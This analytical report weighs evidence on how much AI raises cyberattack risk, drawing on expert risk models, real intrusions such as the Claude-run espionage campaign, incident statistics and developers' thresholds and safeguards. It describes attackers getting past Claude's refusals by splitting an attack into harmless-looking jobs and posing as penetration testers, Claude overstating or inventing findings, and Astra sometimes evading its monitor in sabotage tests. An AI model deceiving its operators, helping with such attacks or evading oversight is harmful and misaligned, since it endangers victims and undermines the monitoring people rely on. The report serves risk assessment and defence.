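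The link is even weaker for some steps in the ransomware scenario. The researchers used Cybench to estimate how AI would affect ransom negotiations, reasoning that some of its challenges involve cryptography and that strong encryption might put pressure on the victim. They admit that neither benchmark is ideal. Some experts in the later study thought a model that was good at coding would probably negotiate well. Others thought training had made the two skills less closely related, and that whether a victim pays depends mostly on company policy.

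The experts also disagreed about whether better AI would create new gangs. Some argued that the hardest part of joining the ransomware business is getting accepted by a supplier, citing LockBit, which had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others replied that newcomers could use old ransomware whose code is public. A higher benchmark score wouldn't settle this, because the disagreement is about how criminals do business.

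Murray and colleagues reply that precise guesses are easier to correct than vague ones. A critic can't easily find the mistake in a report that calls the risk "moderate". But if the report puts the chance of moving through a network at 70%, a critic who believes it's 90% can substitute that figure and see that the success rate rises by almost a third. The researchers also point out that nuclear power regulators use expert estimates.

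This is a good reason to publish the numbers, but not to believe them. Knowing where experts disagree doesn't show who is right, so correcting the numbers still requires evidence. Nuclear engineers can often get that evidence from tests and failure records for individual parts. It is harder to get for ransomware, because gangs don't publish their failed attempts and many victims don't disclose the successful ones.

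### Human experts and simulated ones

The full study used a more careful process than the pilot. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. After discussing their reasons in a workshop, the experts gave a second set of estimates.

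This took so much work that human experts assessed only the ransomware scenario for smaller companies. For the other eight, the researchers relied on Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five experts, including a malware specialist and a threat intelligence analyst. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values. Any comparison between scenarios therefore depends on the simulated experts, as does the finding that AI had already increased the risk in seven of the nine.

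The two groups' probabilities differed by 6% on average, and never by more than 15%, on the scenario they both assessed. This agreement supports the simulated experts less than it seems to, because both groups started from the same baselines, most of which were already high. If a step has an 80% baseline and nobody expects AI to make it harder, all the estimates must fall within 20 points of each other. Both groups could also be wrong despite agreeing.

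The human and simulated experts agreed much less about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of gangs or the size of the damage, where the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. Because the formula multiplies these quantities, the human experts predicted a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. The dollar figures above for the case with AI come from the simulated experts, so they are at the low end.

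The simulated experts also made some odd mistakes, sometimes predicting less uplift from a model that could solve a harder task, even though the instructions said it could solve all the easier ones too. In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, their estimates implied that the AI of late 2025 had reduced the risk. They explained that unreliable tools would get in the way of skilled attackers, which is possible. But Murray and colleagues found that part of the apparent fall occurred because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which removed some of the most damaging possibilities and lowered the average.

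Human experts also struggled with uncertainty. Someone whose guess is far from everyone else's should usually give a wide range, and the researchers measured how consistently each expert did this. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency and 0 is no relationship, the nine experts scored between 0.08 and 0.8, averaging 0.38. One expert gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability. Another gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they overlooked it.

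### When the benchmarks run out

The risk models can't distinguish between AI models that solve everything in both benchmarks. A model that barely solves the hardest tasks and one that solves them easily would get the same estimate, $196 million a year in the ransomware scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could already solve 55% of the Cybench challenges its developer ran in 2025. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on *ExploitBench* suggests that the latest models are near or past the limit of Cybench as well. If so, the third column of the table now describes current AI, and the table has no estimate for more capable models.

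Researchers could switch to harder benchmarks, but experts would then have to redo all their estimates. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reviews more than 20 tests that could contribute to such estimates. Using several at once would give a fuller picture of a model's skills but quickly become unmanageable. With five levels on each of three benchmarks, an expert would have to consider 125 combinations for every quantity they estimate. Simulated experts could do this with little effort, but someone would first have to show that their answers are reliable.

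Higher scores on the same type of test also wouldn't reflect other changes that affect risk. The risk models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI and that defenders don't improve their defences. These assumptions could lead to overestimates of the damage from a well-guarded AI model, particularly if defenders are using it to fix flaws. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the result by the probability that attackers can get past the AI model's safeguards. This would be a simple improvement, but it would require another estimate.

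### How the estimates compare with later evidence

Neither paper checks its estimates of AI's effect against a trial or real incidents. DeepMind used incidents to choose what to test, but it didn't examine whether attackers gained most where its model scored best. SaferAI compared its estimates with ransom payments, but only for the scenario without AI.

The later experiments allow a rough comparison for one step of the ransomware scenario, moving through a network. The simulated experts thought that even an AI able to solve both benchmarks would raise a gang's chance of success at this step only from 65% to 71%, because a properly divided network would stop an intruder however capable the AI was. But when Yu and colleagues gave an agent to people who already knew how to test networks, the share who reached the internal machines rose from 15% to 65%. The Astra models' results on Zero Energy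 also suggest that AI helps more with this step than the simulated experts thought.

These results make it doubtful that the benefit of better AI levels off at 71%. The sevenfold discrepancy that Anterola and colleagues found between their estimate and a test result is in the same direction. But the results don't give the correct figure for a ransomware gang, because the people in the experiment worked alone and reaching the internal network was only part of what the gang in the risk model has to do. A professional gang also starts with more skill, so it has less room to improve.

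RAND's trial is harder to compare, even though its lead author, Jair Aguirre, also worked on the risk models. Its participants were not established gangs, and its margins of error were too wide to distinguish an efficacy uplift of 1.7 from one of 1. A better check would be to give experts a new model's scores, have them predict the results of a trial step by step, and then run the trial. Researchers could do this for attacks by novices or professional testers, but for state espionage they would still have to rely on estimates and whatever investigators discover about real attacks.

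## What real intrusions show

None of the experts who estimated AI's value to ransomware gangs had watched a gang use it. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and Amazon each investigated intruders who relied heavily on language models, which gave them a partial view of real attackers. One group apparently worked for a state and had plenty of skill and money. The other was a criminal operation of one or a few people with little skill or money.

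### An espionage campaign run with Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group attacked roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

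The operators had built software that divided an attack into small technical jobs, gave each job to a copy of Claude and kept track of the results. They got past Claude's safeguards partly because each job looked harmless by itself. They also claimed to work for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences. Anthropic eventually noticed the sustained activity and banned the accounts, but by then the group had already broken into some of its targets.

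| Phase | What Claude did | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost nothing | Selected the organisations |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped systems and services, for several targets at once | Set it to work |
| Breaking in | Found flaws, then wrote and tested exploits | Approved the move from looking to attacking |
| Moving through the network | Collected login details and tried them on other systems | Reviewed the stolen logins and authorised their use |
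| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Decided what to take |
| Handover | Wrote records of the whole attack | Apparently passed lasting access to other teams |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. Its shorter public summary says people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

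AI's share of the work does not measure uplift. If people did only 10–20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations, a large uplift in volume. But that estimate ignores the labour of building the software and assumes that a shortage of staff had limited the group. It also doesn't show whether each operation was more likely to succeed. If "a handful" means three to six, the group got into 10–20% of its targets, but skilled people working without AI might have done better or worse.

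Claude also slowed the operators down by often overstating its findings and sometimes inventing them. For example, it reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. A false password fails as soon as the agent tries it, but a public document labelled as a secret is harder to catch because somebody has to know what is already public. Anthropic describes Claude's sorting of the stolen data as a replacement for human analysis but doesn't say how often the sorting was right, so this, like the CIA's AI-generated report, is evidence only that a model did the task.

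Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. That was a fair assessment in November 2025, but newer models have since taken over the defended Zero Energy network without human help.

### Objections about evidence and novelty

Outside researchers objected that Anthropic had published too little for anyone to check its claims. Its report names no victims and contains no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could use to search their own records for the same intruders. Anthropic states high confidence in its attribution to China but gives no supporting evidence.

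Anthropic says it notified the affected organisations and shared information with the authorities and industry partners. Sharing it privately is partly justified, because victims may have good reasons to stay anonymous. But it doesn't help outsiders judge the 80–90% figure, which depends on records that only Anthropic holds. The company could have let independent investigators examine those records in confidence and publish their own estimate.

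The figure is also hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't explain what it counted. A count of commands would inflate the model's share of the work, because the model issues many trivial ones, and would give almost no weight to a human decision about which ministry to attack.

Anthropic's other evidence for autonomy is the speed of the operation. Its summary first gave the rate as thousands of requests per second, which the company corrected a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. Even at the corrected rate, a person could not have typed each instruction. But an ordinary script can send requests that fast, so the rate is evidence of automation and doesn't establish how many decisions Claude made.

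Critics question the attack's novelty because the group mostly used free, widely available penetration testing tools. Anthropic acknowledges the reliance on existing tools, but says the group's own development work went into connecting them. It regards the coordination as the new element, with the model choosing which tool to run and what to try next. Conventional scanning software works through a fixed list of checks and can't decide which tables in an unfamiliar database a spy would want. The critics are right that Claude didn't invent new kinds of attack, but a model can still save a great deal of skilled labour by using existing ones.

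Anthropic also says that less experienced groups can now potentially run attacks on this scale. The case it reports is poor evidence for that, because this group was well funded, professionally organised and able to build the software.

### Six hundred poorly protected devices

The case Amazon reported is a better test of what AI does for unskilled attackers. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably motivated by money, who broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. These devices are firewalls, which control traffic between a company's network and the internet.

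The attacker got into the firewalls by trying commonly reused passwords on the administrators' login pages, which the owners had left open to the internet with weak passwords and no second login factor. Amazon found no sign that the attacker had exploited a vulnerability in the firewalls. The firewalls' settings contained more passwords and a map of the network behind them, which the attacker used to go further into some companies. In the break-ins Amazon confirmed, the attacker copied every login credential in the company's central directory. The attacker also went after backup servers, as ransomware gangs do before they encrypt files, but Amazon doesn't report any ransom demand.

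The evidence is unusually good because the attacker carelessly left a server publicly accessible. Amazon found the server, which held attack plans, details of victims, program code and the attacker's notes, including notes on failures. Amazon published two of the network addresses involved so other defenders could look for the same activity.

The attacker used at least two commercial AI services. One wrote tools and planned attacks, and another offered suggestions when the attacker got stuck inside a network. Once, the attacker gave a service the complete layout of a victim's internal network, with working passwords, and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach the remaining systems. The plans contained accurate commands, along with estimates of how long each step would take and how likely it was to work.

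This approach mostly failed against well-defended companies. The attacker's notes record repeated failures because the company had patched a service, closed the necessary connection, or was running a version the flaw didn't affect. The attacker could not adapt an exploit or work out why one had failed. The final notes on one confirmed victim describe its main systems as "well-protected". After failures like these, the attacker usually moved on to an easier company.

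This resembles the result of RAND's trial, in which chatbots helped novices most at the start and hardly anyone finished the harder attack chains. It also has the same limitation, since the attacker used AI mainly as an adviser and programmer. An agent that tests and corrects its own exploits might have got past some of the obstacles.

Amazon judges that the campaign would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team. That is plausible for the custom tools, which were numerous and written in several programming languages. It is less convincing for the break-ins, because criminals have long used simple software to try common passwords across the internet. AI may have helped more afterwards, when the attacker had hundreds of stolen settings files to process. Nobody can say how many of the 600 devices the attacker would have reached without AI.

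### More attacks in autumn 2026

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used what the NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks, which let a model operate hacking tools and were originally meant for authorised security testing. They combined these with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the effects on victims ranged from outages to system takeovers.

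The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses that attackers exploited, and said the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. Yet *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC also said the frameworks together contributed to "an uplift in capability". The two statements are compatible if the uplift comes from speed and persistence. A person could find a forgotten password on a company's website, but would have to spend days looking through thousands of useless pages, whereas an agent can check them all with little effort.

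The agents also generate a lot of conspicuous activity, so a company that monitors its network should detect them easily. The NCSC warns that future frameworks may be stealthier. For now, it thinks ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

A case from the security firm CrowdStrike shows how little direction an attacker may need to give an AI agent. The attacker chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked the agent to find a way in, without saying where to look or how. After 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a well-known type of flaw in how the organisation's software handled database requests. CrowdStrike analyst Eric Loui told a conference that the company was following dozens of groups that increasingly leave such decisions to agents. Many use older models with weak safeguards, and if the model refuses, they start a new session and try again.

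The NCSC's post gives no figures for the rise. Three weeks earlier, British officials were still saying that exploitation was not rising in line with the number of flaws found. The agency may have received reports late, since victims often take weeks to discover a break-in. AI-assisted attacks could also rise without an equal rise in the total if existing criminals are switching from older tools.

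Figures on the total come from a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms about October, reported in Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Most firms reported large increases, many of them between 30% and 100%, but they counted different things.

| Firm | October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sygnia | Attacks three times as high as a year earlier |
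| Cisco | Incidents more than double the 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents up 72% on a year earlier |
| LevelBlue | Incidents up 60% |
| Rapid7 | Incidents up 41%, but severe incidents level |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents up 27% |
| Sophos | Incidents flat, but billable hours up 23% |
| Huntress | Incidents flat |

Other firms reported requests for help, which rose even faster. Wiz had three times as many requests to investigate suspected breaches, and GuidePoint Security had five times as many calls from regular customers. Requests are a poor measure of attacks when firms are turning victims away, because those victims then call other firms. If every firm can take only half the victims who call, victims make two calls on average, and total calls double with no increase in attacks. The increases in incidents that firms handled are better evidence, though a firm that is already full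 will undercount attacks.

Rapid7's result fits the pattern in Amazon's case. If all incidents rose 41% while severe ones stayed level, the severe share fell by nearly a third. Attackers were getting into more places without causing serious damage more often. Christiaan Beek, a vice president at Rapid7, described the increase as a year-long climb, so the autumn's new agents don't fully explain it.

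### A steady share of a growing total

The number of flaws that attackers exploit is a less direct measure, but researchers count it more consistently. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, November 2026) reported that more than 100,000 new flaws had been published that year, more than twice VulnCheck's count for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It puts the share of flaws that attackers exploit at about 1.4%, much the same as before, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026).

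Even if the share of flaws that are exploited stays steady, the number exploited doubles when the total doubles. At 1.4%, a year with 48,000 new flaws has about 670 exploited ones, and a year with 100,000 has 1,400. A security team has to deal with each of those 1,400 urgently and work out which of the other 98,600 can safely wait.

Two other organisations have measured the same trend:

| Who counted | Newly published flaws | Exploited flaws |
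|---|---|---|
| Cisco Talos | Up 105% in a year | Additions to CISA's catalogue up 37% |
| Google | 5,045 in January 2026, 10,740 in August | 141 from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025 |

*Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports Talos figures in which the share of vulnerabilities that were exploited fell by about a third, though the number exploited still grew. Microsoft's October update, for example, contained 1,415 warnings about flaws, only one of which attackers were known to have used. Talos expects the surge in discoveries to level off once AI has worked through old code.

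Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports Google's count of about 18 exploited flaws a month in 2026, up two thirds from 11 a month in 2025. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, gives Google's figure for the growth in exploitation as almost 100%, presumably from a different comparison period. Both are well above Talos's 37%. The three organisations evidently have different standards for what counts as exploited, so their totals are not directly comparable, but all show a substantial increase.

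Google's researchers attribute the increase mainly to flaws that already had a patch rather than to zero-days. One of them, Kelli Vanderlee, suggests that attackers may find it easier to have a model compare the old and new versions of a program, which reveals what the patch fixed. The freight company, with its missing update, would be exposed to this kind of attack. If Vanderlee is right, AI is shortening the time between a patch's release and the first attack on companies that have not applied it.

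Much of what AI has added to the public record is explanation. By mid-August 2026, VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 published exploits and write-ups, 87% of the previous year's total. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that the most common reason for rejecting a collection of files was that it contained no exploit code. AI-written descriptions and placeholders were more common than AI-written exploits, working or fake. In July, a VulnCheck researcher said in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) that AI was so far helping people research flaws more than exploit them. Public files are an imperfect guide to how much AI helps with exploitation, because a criminal with a working exploit has little reason to publish it.

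Counts of exploited flaws also miss a lot of the harm. One flaw may let attackers into ten companies or ten thousand. The break-ins at more than 600 FortiGate devices would add nothing to the count, since the attacker got in with passwords.

### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, became public before most site owners could react. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026), researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October. Claims Journal reports that European governments took websites offline the same day.

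Attackers produced a working exploit. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) reported that attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers by 26 October. But nobody had reported mass exploitation.

One explanation is that the emergency response worked, because so many owners patched or disconnected their sites. Another is that the exploit needed conditions that a decoy provides and most real websites don't. Some attackers may also have got in unnoticed and waited, since five days is a short time to discover a break-in. The Reuters survey, published at the end of November, mentions the PHP flaws as part of a bad October but doesn't trace any of the firms' incidents to them. This is weak evidence against a hidden wave of attacks, because the survey mainly covered the number of incidents, not how each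 began.

In this case, AI helped the researchers who found the flaws. It is unknown whether it also helped the people who attacked the decoys. A skilled person could have written the exploit from the published fix without AI.

### What incidents cannot establish

Real intrusions have no control group. Anthropic could count the intrusions that the espionage group carried out with Claude, but it couldn't watch the same group attack the same 30 organisations without Claude. Amazon's statement that the FortiGate campaign would have needed a larger team without AI is an expert's guess.

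Investigators also see an unrepresentative sample of attackers. Suppose 100 careful groups and 100 careless ones use AI, and investigators catch 10% of the careful groups and 60% of the careless ones. They will know of 70 groups, 60 of them careless, and may conclude that AI mostly attracts amateurs. The FortiGate attacker was discovered after leaving the plans on an open server, a mistake a competent attacker would not have made. The bias therefore tends to hide the cases in which AI helped a skilled attacker most.

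The number of known cases also depends on how hard companies look for them. Malpedia, a public catalogue of malware research, lists 37 tracked groups under a report on misuse that Anthropic published in September 2026. A growing list could mean that more people are misusing Claude, that Anthropic has become better at catching them, or both.

Most of the organisations that publish this evidence have something to sell. Anthropic ends its account by advising security teams to use AI for defence, and Amazon's includes a list of its own security products. Incident-response firms benefit when companies fear break-ins. These interests affect which cases the organisations publish and how they describe them, but they don't make the facts wrong. Some of the evidence runs against the publishers' interests, such as the flat incident counts from Sophos and Huntress. Victims also have a reason to blame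 advanced AI, because it sounds less embarrassing than admitting that the attacker used an old password.

It is often unclear whether an attacker used a model. A company's records show what an intruder did on its network, but investigators have to infer from the speed or style of the attack whether an agent was involved. If the attacker ran an open model on a private computer, no AI company has a record either. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) notes that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had used AI. His statement would be true whether an agent carried out the break-in or a criminal only used a chatbot to correct spelling.

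Some of these problems have partial solutions. Researchers could keep a fixed set of decoy servers online and record how often, how quickly and how thoroughly attackers probed them each month. That would avoid relying on victims' reports, although attackers may learn to recognise decoys. AI companies could also track a group's attacks after banning it. If the attacks slow for months, the model was probably important to the group, but if they continue at the same rate, the group either didn't need the model or had another one ready. No one could tell which unless other companies shared what they saw.

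### Old flaws and scarce expertise

Some people have long argued that AI is unlikely to change much, because attackers already succeed with old flaws and weak passwords and have never needed rare skills. Others argue that many more people would attack companies if they knew how, and that a shortage of expertise has protected potential victims.

The evidence supports the first argument's account of how attackers get in. The FortiGate attacker used passwords, the NCSC found no novel weaknesses, and Google found no flood of zero-days. But AI could still add a lot, because easy targets can be plentiful and still take a lot of work to find. Suppose 5% of companies have an easy way in. A criminal who examines 20 companies a month by hand would find one victim on average. An agent that examines 2,000 a month would find 100, although the chance of success against each company is still 5%.

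Labour and basic competence therefore seem to have been scarcer than deep expertise, at least for attacks on poorly defended companies. This would explain why incidents rose at many firms while Rapid7's severe incidents did not. It would also mean that SaferAI was right to include both the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds in its risk models.

The argument about expertise is stronger for well-defended targets. The FortiGate attacker reached such targets but failed, despite having an accurate plan, for lack of the skill to change it. The state group had that skill and used Claude to save labour. If a shortage of expertise protected these targets, stronger agents should eventually let unskilled attackers break into them. There is no clear public case of this yet, but the strongest agents have been available only since the autumn.

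More break-ins also create work that agents have not taken over, such as negotiating ransoms. Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal, told Reuters about an American company that agreed to pay a ransomware gang in October. The gang replied that it was too busy and would return when it had capacity. This is one anecdote from a firm that was turning victims away, but it suggests that a gang can now break into companies faster than it can negotiate with them. A gang that also automated its negotiations could collect from more victims without getting better at hacking.

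## Company thresholds and rules on who may use a model to exploit flaws

An AI company has to choose a model's safeguards before outsiders can misuse it, so evidence from real intrusions comes too late to guide a release. Most large developers therefore publish thresholds, each of which describes a dangerous ability and commits the company to extra safeguards once a model has it. Some thresholds describe uplift to a person, and others describe what a model can do by itself.

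### How companies word their thresholds

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the cyber thresholds its member companies were using in January 2026.

| Company | Key wording | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "material uplift" for "a moderately skilled actor" | Help to a person |
| Google DeepMind | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" | Help to a person |
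| Microsoft (High level) | "meaningful uplift to a low-to-medium skilled actor's ability" | Help to a person |
| Anthropic | "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" | Either |
| Meta | "Automated end-to-end compromise" of a well-protected company network | The model alone |
| OpenAI (Critical level) | Zero-day exploits in many hardened systems "without human intervention" | The model alone |

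Amazon describes the attacker most specifically, as someone with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive hacking. The baseline is publicly available research and tools, and the attacker's objective is to find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. But Amazon doesn't define "material". RAND estimated that chatbots raised novices' completion of its easiest attack chain by 18 percentage points, and Amazon's wording doesn't make clear whether a gain of that size would be material for its more skilled attacker.

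The Frontier Model Forum says the words "significant", "meaningful" and "material" are ambiguous and suggests that companies agree on definitions. It also says that most thresholds concern unskilled attackers and ignore experts. Microsoft is an exception, because its highest level includes a model that lets a well-resourced expert develop new strategies against hardened targets. Ignoring experts matters because Yu and colleagues found large gains among people who already knew how to test networks.

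Google DeepMind considers uplift "sufficient" if it adds enough expected harm "at severe scale". To apply that literally, the company would have to estimate how many attackers would use the model and how much damage they would do. SaferAI tried this for one type of ransomware attack, and its estimates ranged from $9 million to $1.7 billion a year. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that such assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Google allows for this by setting lower "alert thresholds", meant to flag a model before it reaches the dangerous level.

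Thresholds based only on the model's own abilities can also be vague. Companies haven't agreed on which security practices make a target "hardened", and "many" systems could mean five or fifty. But an evaluator can at least define "hardened" before a test and then check whether the attack worked. To establish "material uplift", an evaluator needs agreement on how much uplift counts as material, and must also compare the results with those of people who don't have the model.

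Anthropic has dropped cyberattacks from the thresholds in its main safety policy. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research. The company says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate compliance framework, which it published to comply with Californian law.

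OpenAI uses uplift wording for biology but not for hacking. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. "Counterfactual" here means compared with what novices could have done with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI keeps that baseline fixed so that a series of small increases doesn't go unnoticed.

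A model reaches OpenAI's High level for cyber if it removes bottlenecks to attacks, for example by automating them against "reasonably hardened targets". The difference from biology makes sense, because hacking involves no laboratory work. But the distinction became less clear in December 2025, when OpenAI explained that High also included models that could "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions.

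### How OpenAI rated Astra as Critical

OpenAI rates a model High if it significantly increases an existing risk, and Critical if it could create a new kind of threat. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development as well. In cyber, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal.

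Both levels concern what OpenAI calls severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SaferAI's most likely estimate for its ransomware scenario was $196 million a year, even with AI that solves both benchmarks, which is about a thousandth of that amount. A model could therefore greatly increase the harm to companies like the freight company without coming near the harm these thresholds cover.

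On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on evaluations from the previous few days and on experts' assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent.

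If a model is rated Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI let work that met the stricter rules continue, and on 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. Outsiders can't easily judge whether this followed the rule, because that depends on when OpenAI finished specifying its safeguards, and the full report on them is internal.

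On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later, together with its *Safety overview* (2026). The framework allows such a release if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, although Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) had described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release. An internal safety group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. No outside approval is required.

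### What evidence the rating required

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) bases the rating on automated benchmarks, including *ExploitBench*, tests that OpenAI's experts supervised, and Irregular's external evaluation. None of these compared people using Astra with people without it.

In the supervised tests, which OpenAI calls "expert-led", experts gave Astra a goal, a target's source code and some common tools, and let it use the web and up to 64 subordinate agents. But they weren't allowed to give it ideas or steer its research, so the tests measured the model's own ability rather than that of a skilled operator using it.

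In the browser test, Astra had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Spotting this problem was the experts' only visible contribution. An attacker could have spotted it without their expertise, because the attack would probably have failed on an ordinary computer. Astra's attack on the operating system worked within 12 hours.

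Expert guidance therefore can't explain why Astra succeeded here while Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The remaining possible reasons include different definitions of "hardened" and the lack of public internet access in Irregular's tests.

The evidence fits the zero-day condition better than the whole-attack condition, although the supervised tests covered only one browser and one operating system, fewer than the "many" in the condition. Astra also broke 10 of 22 targets in another OpenAI test, nearly all through zero-days, but those targets were software components that OpenAI doesn't rely on as its main defence. Rating the model Critical was still reasonable, because doing so wrongly would cause delays and unnecessary refusals, while failing to do so when it was warranted could expose widely used systems.

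At the time of the rating, there was less evidence that Astra could plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened network. It had solved nine of Irregular's ten long attack scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. The Zero Energy results came three months later and are much stronger evidence, though the models started inside that network.

OpenAI considered uplift when thinking about safeguards. It asked whether Astra would reduce the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs to cause each of three disasters: an exploit that spreads by itself, an attack on industrial control systems and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. Those are the right questions, but the published cyber evaluations don't measure these reductions for human attackers.

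### The safeguards on Astra

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and added several automatic checks. One monitors the model's internal activity for signs that it is about to produce something dangerous, and can pause the answer while another system reviews it. Others scan conversations for cyber and biological topics and pass suspicious ones to a model trained to apply OpenAI's rules. Astra refuses more types of request from accounts that look risky.

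In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only each model's own refusals, not the surrounding checks. Four outside firms tested the full system and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches found some jailbreaks that got help with exploits, and the company says it has addressed them.

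Other safeguards are meant to stop Astra itself from acting without permission. A monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task, but because it runs alongside the model, harm can occur before the task is stopped. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring during simulated sabotage, it sometimes succeeded. This weakens the case for relying on the monitor, although Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules in ordinary tests.

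### Why the same request can come from either side

Suppose an employee of the freight company learns that its web server has a known flaw. Installing the update would stop bookings for a day, so the employee asks a model for an exploit to test whether the flaw works on this server. The thief who wants the customer records asks for the same thing. The same code would correctly answer both, and a model can't tell from the request who owns the server.

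Some requests favour defenders more clearly than others. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, the general version of Astra reviews code for security and writes patches but refuses to create demonstration exploits.

OpenAI also separates the two sides by giving different people different models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* describes two tiers of its Daybreak programme for vetted defenders, introduced in August 2026. Daybreak Blue offered GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer layer of cyber safeguards. Daybreak Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive model for checking exploits and advanced vulnerability research. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber as High, not Critical.

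GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95% of a set of advanced security requests, such as combining exploits or getting past a login. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5%, and the Daybreak Blue version 2%. These percentages measure how often a model helped, but not how much its help improved anyone's abilities.

The 2% makes Daybreak Blue look almost useless, but that set consists largely of work the tier isn't meant to allow. OpenAI later published results for more ordinary security work:

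| Work requested | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| Advanced requests | 1.5% | 2% | – | 3.5% |

With Blue access, both models also completed all requests to find, analyse and patch flaws. The distinction between the public and Blue users therefore matters most, because a Blue user can get the exploit that the freight company's employee wanted. OpenAI says its published *ExploitBench* result for Astra reflects what the model can do with Blue access, so the vetting controls who can use a powerful tool.

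### What identity checks can add

Organisations can apply to join Daybreak on behalf of their teams, and individuals can verify their identity and request access. Individual members must turn on stronger account security to use Blue. OpenAI says it is taking steps to restrict high-risk organisations and places.

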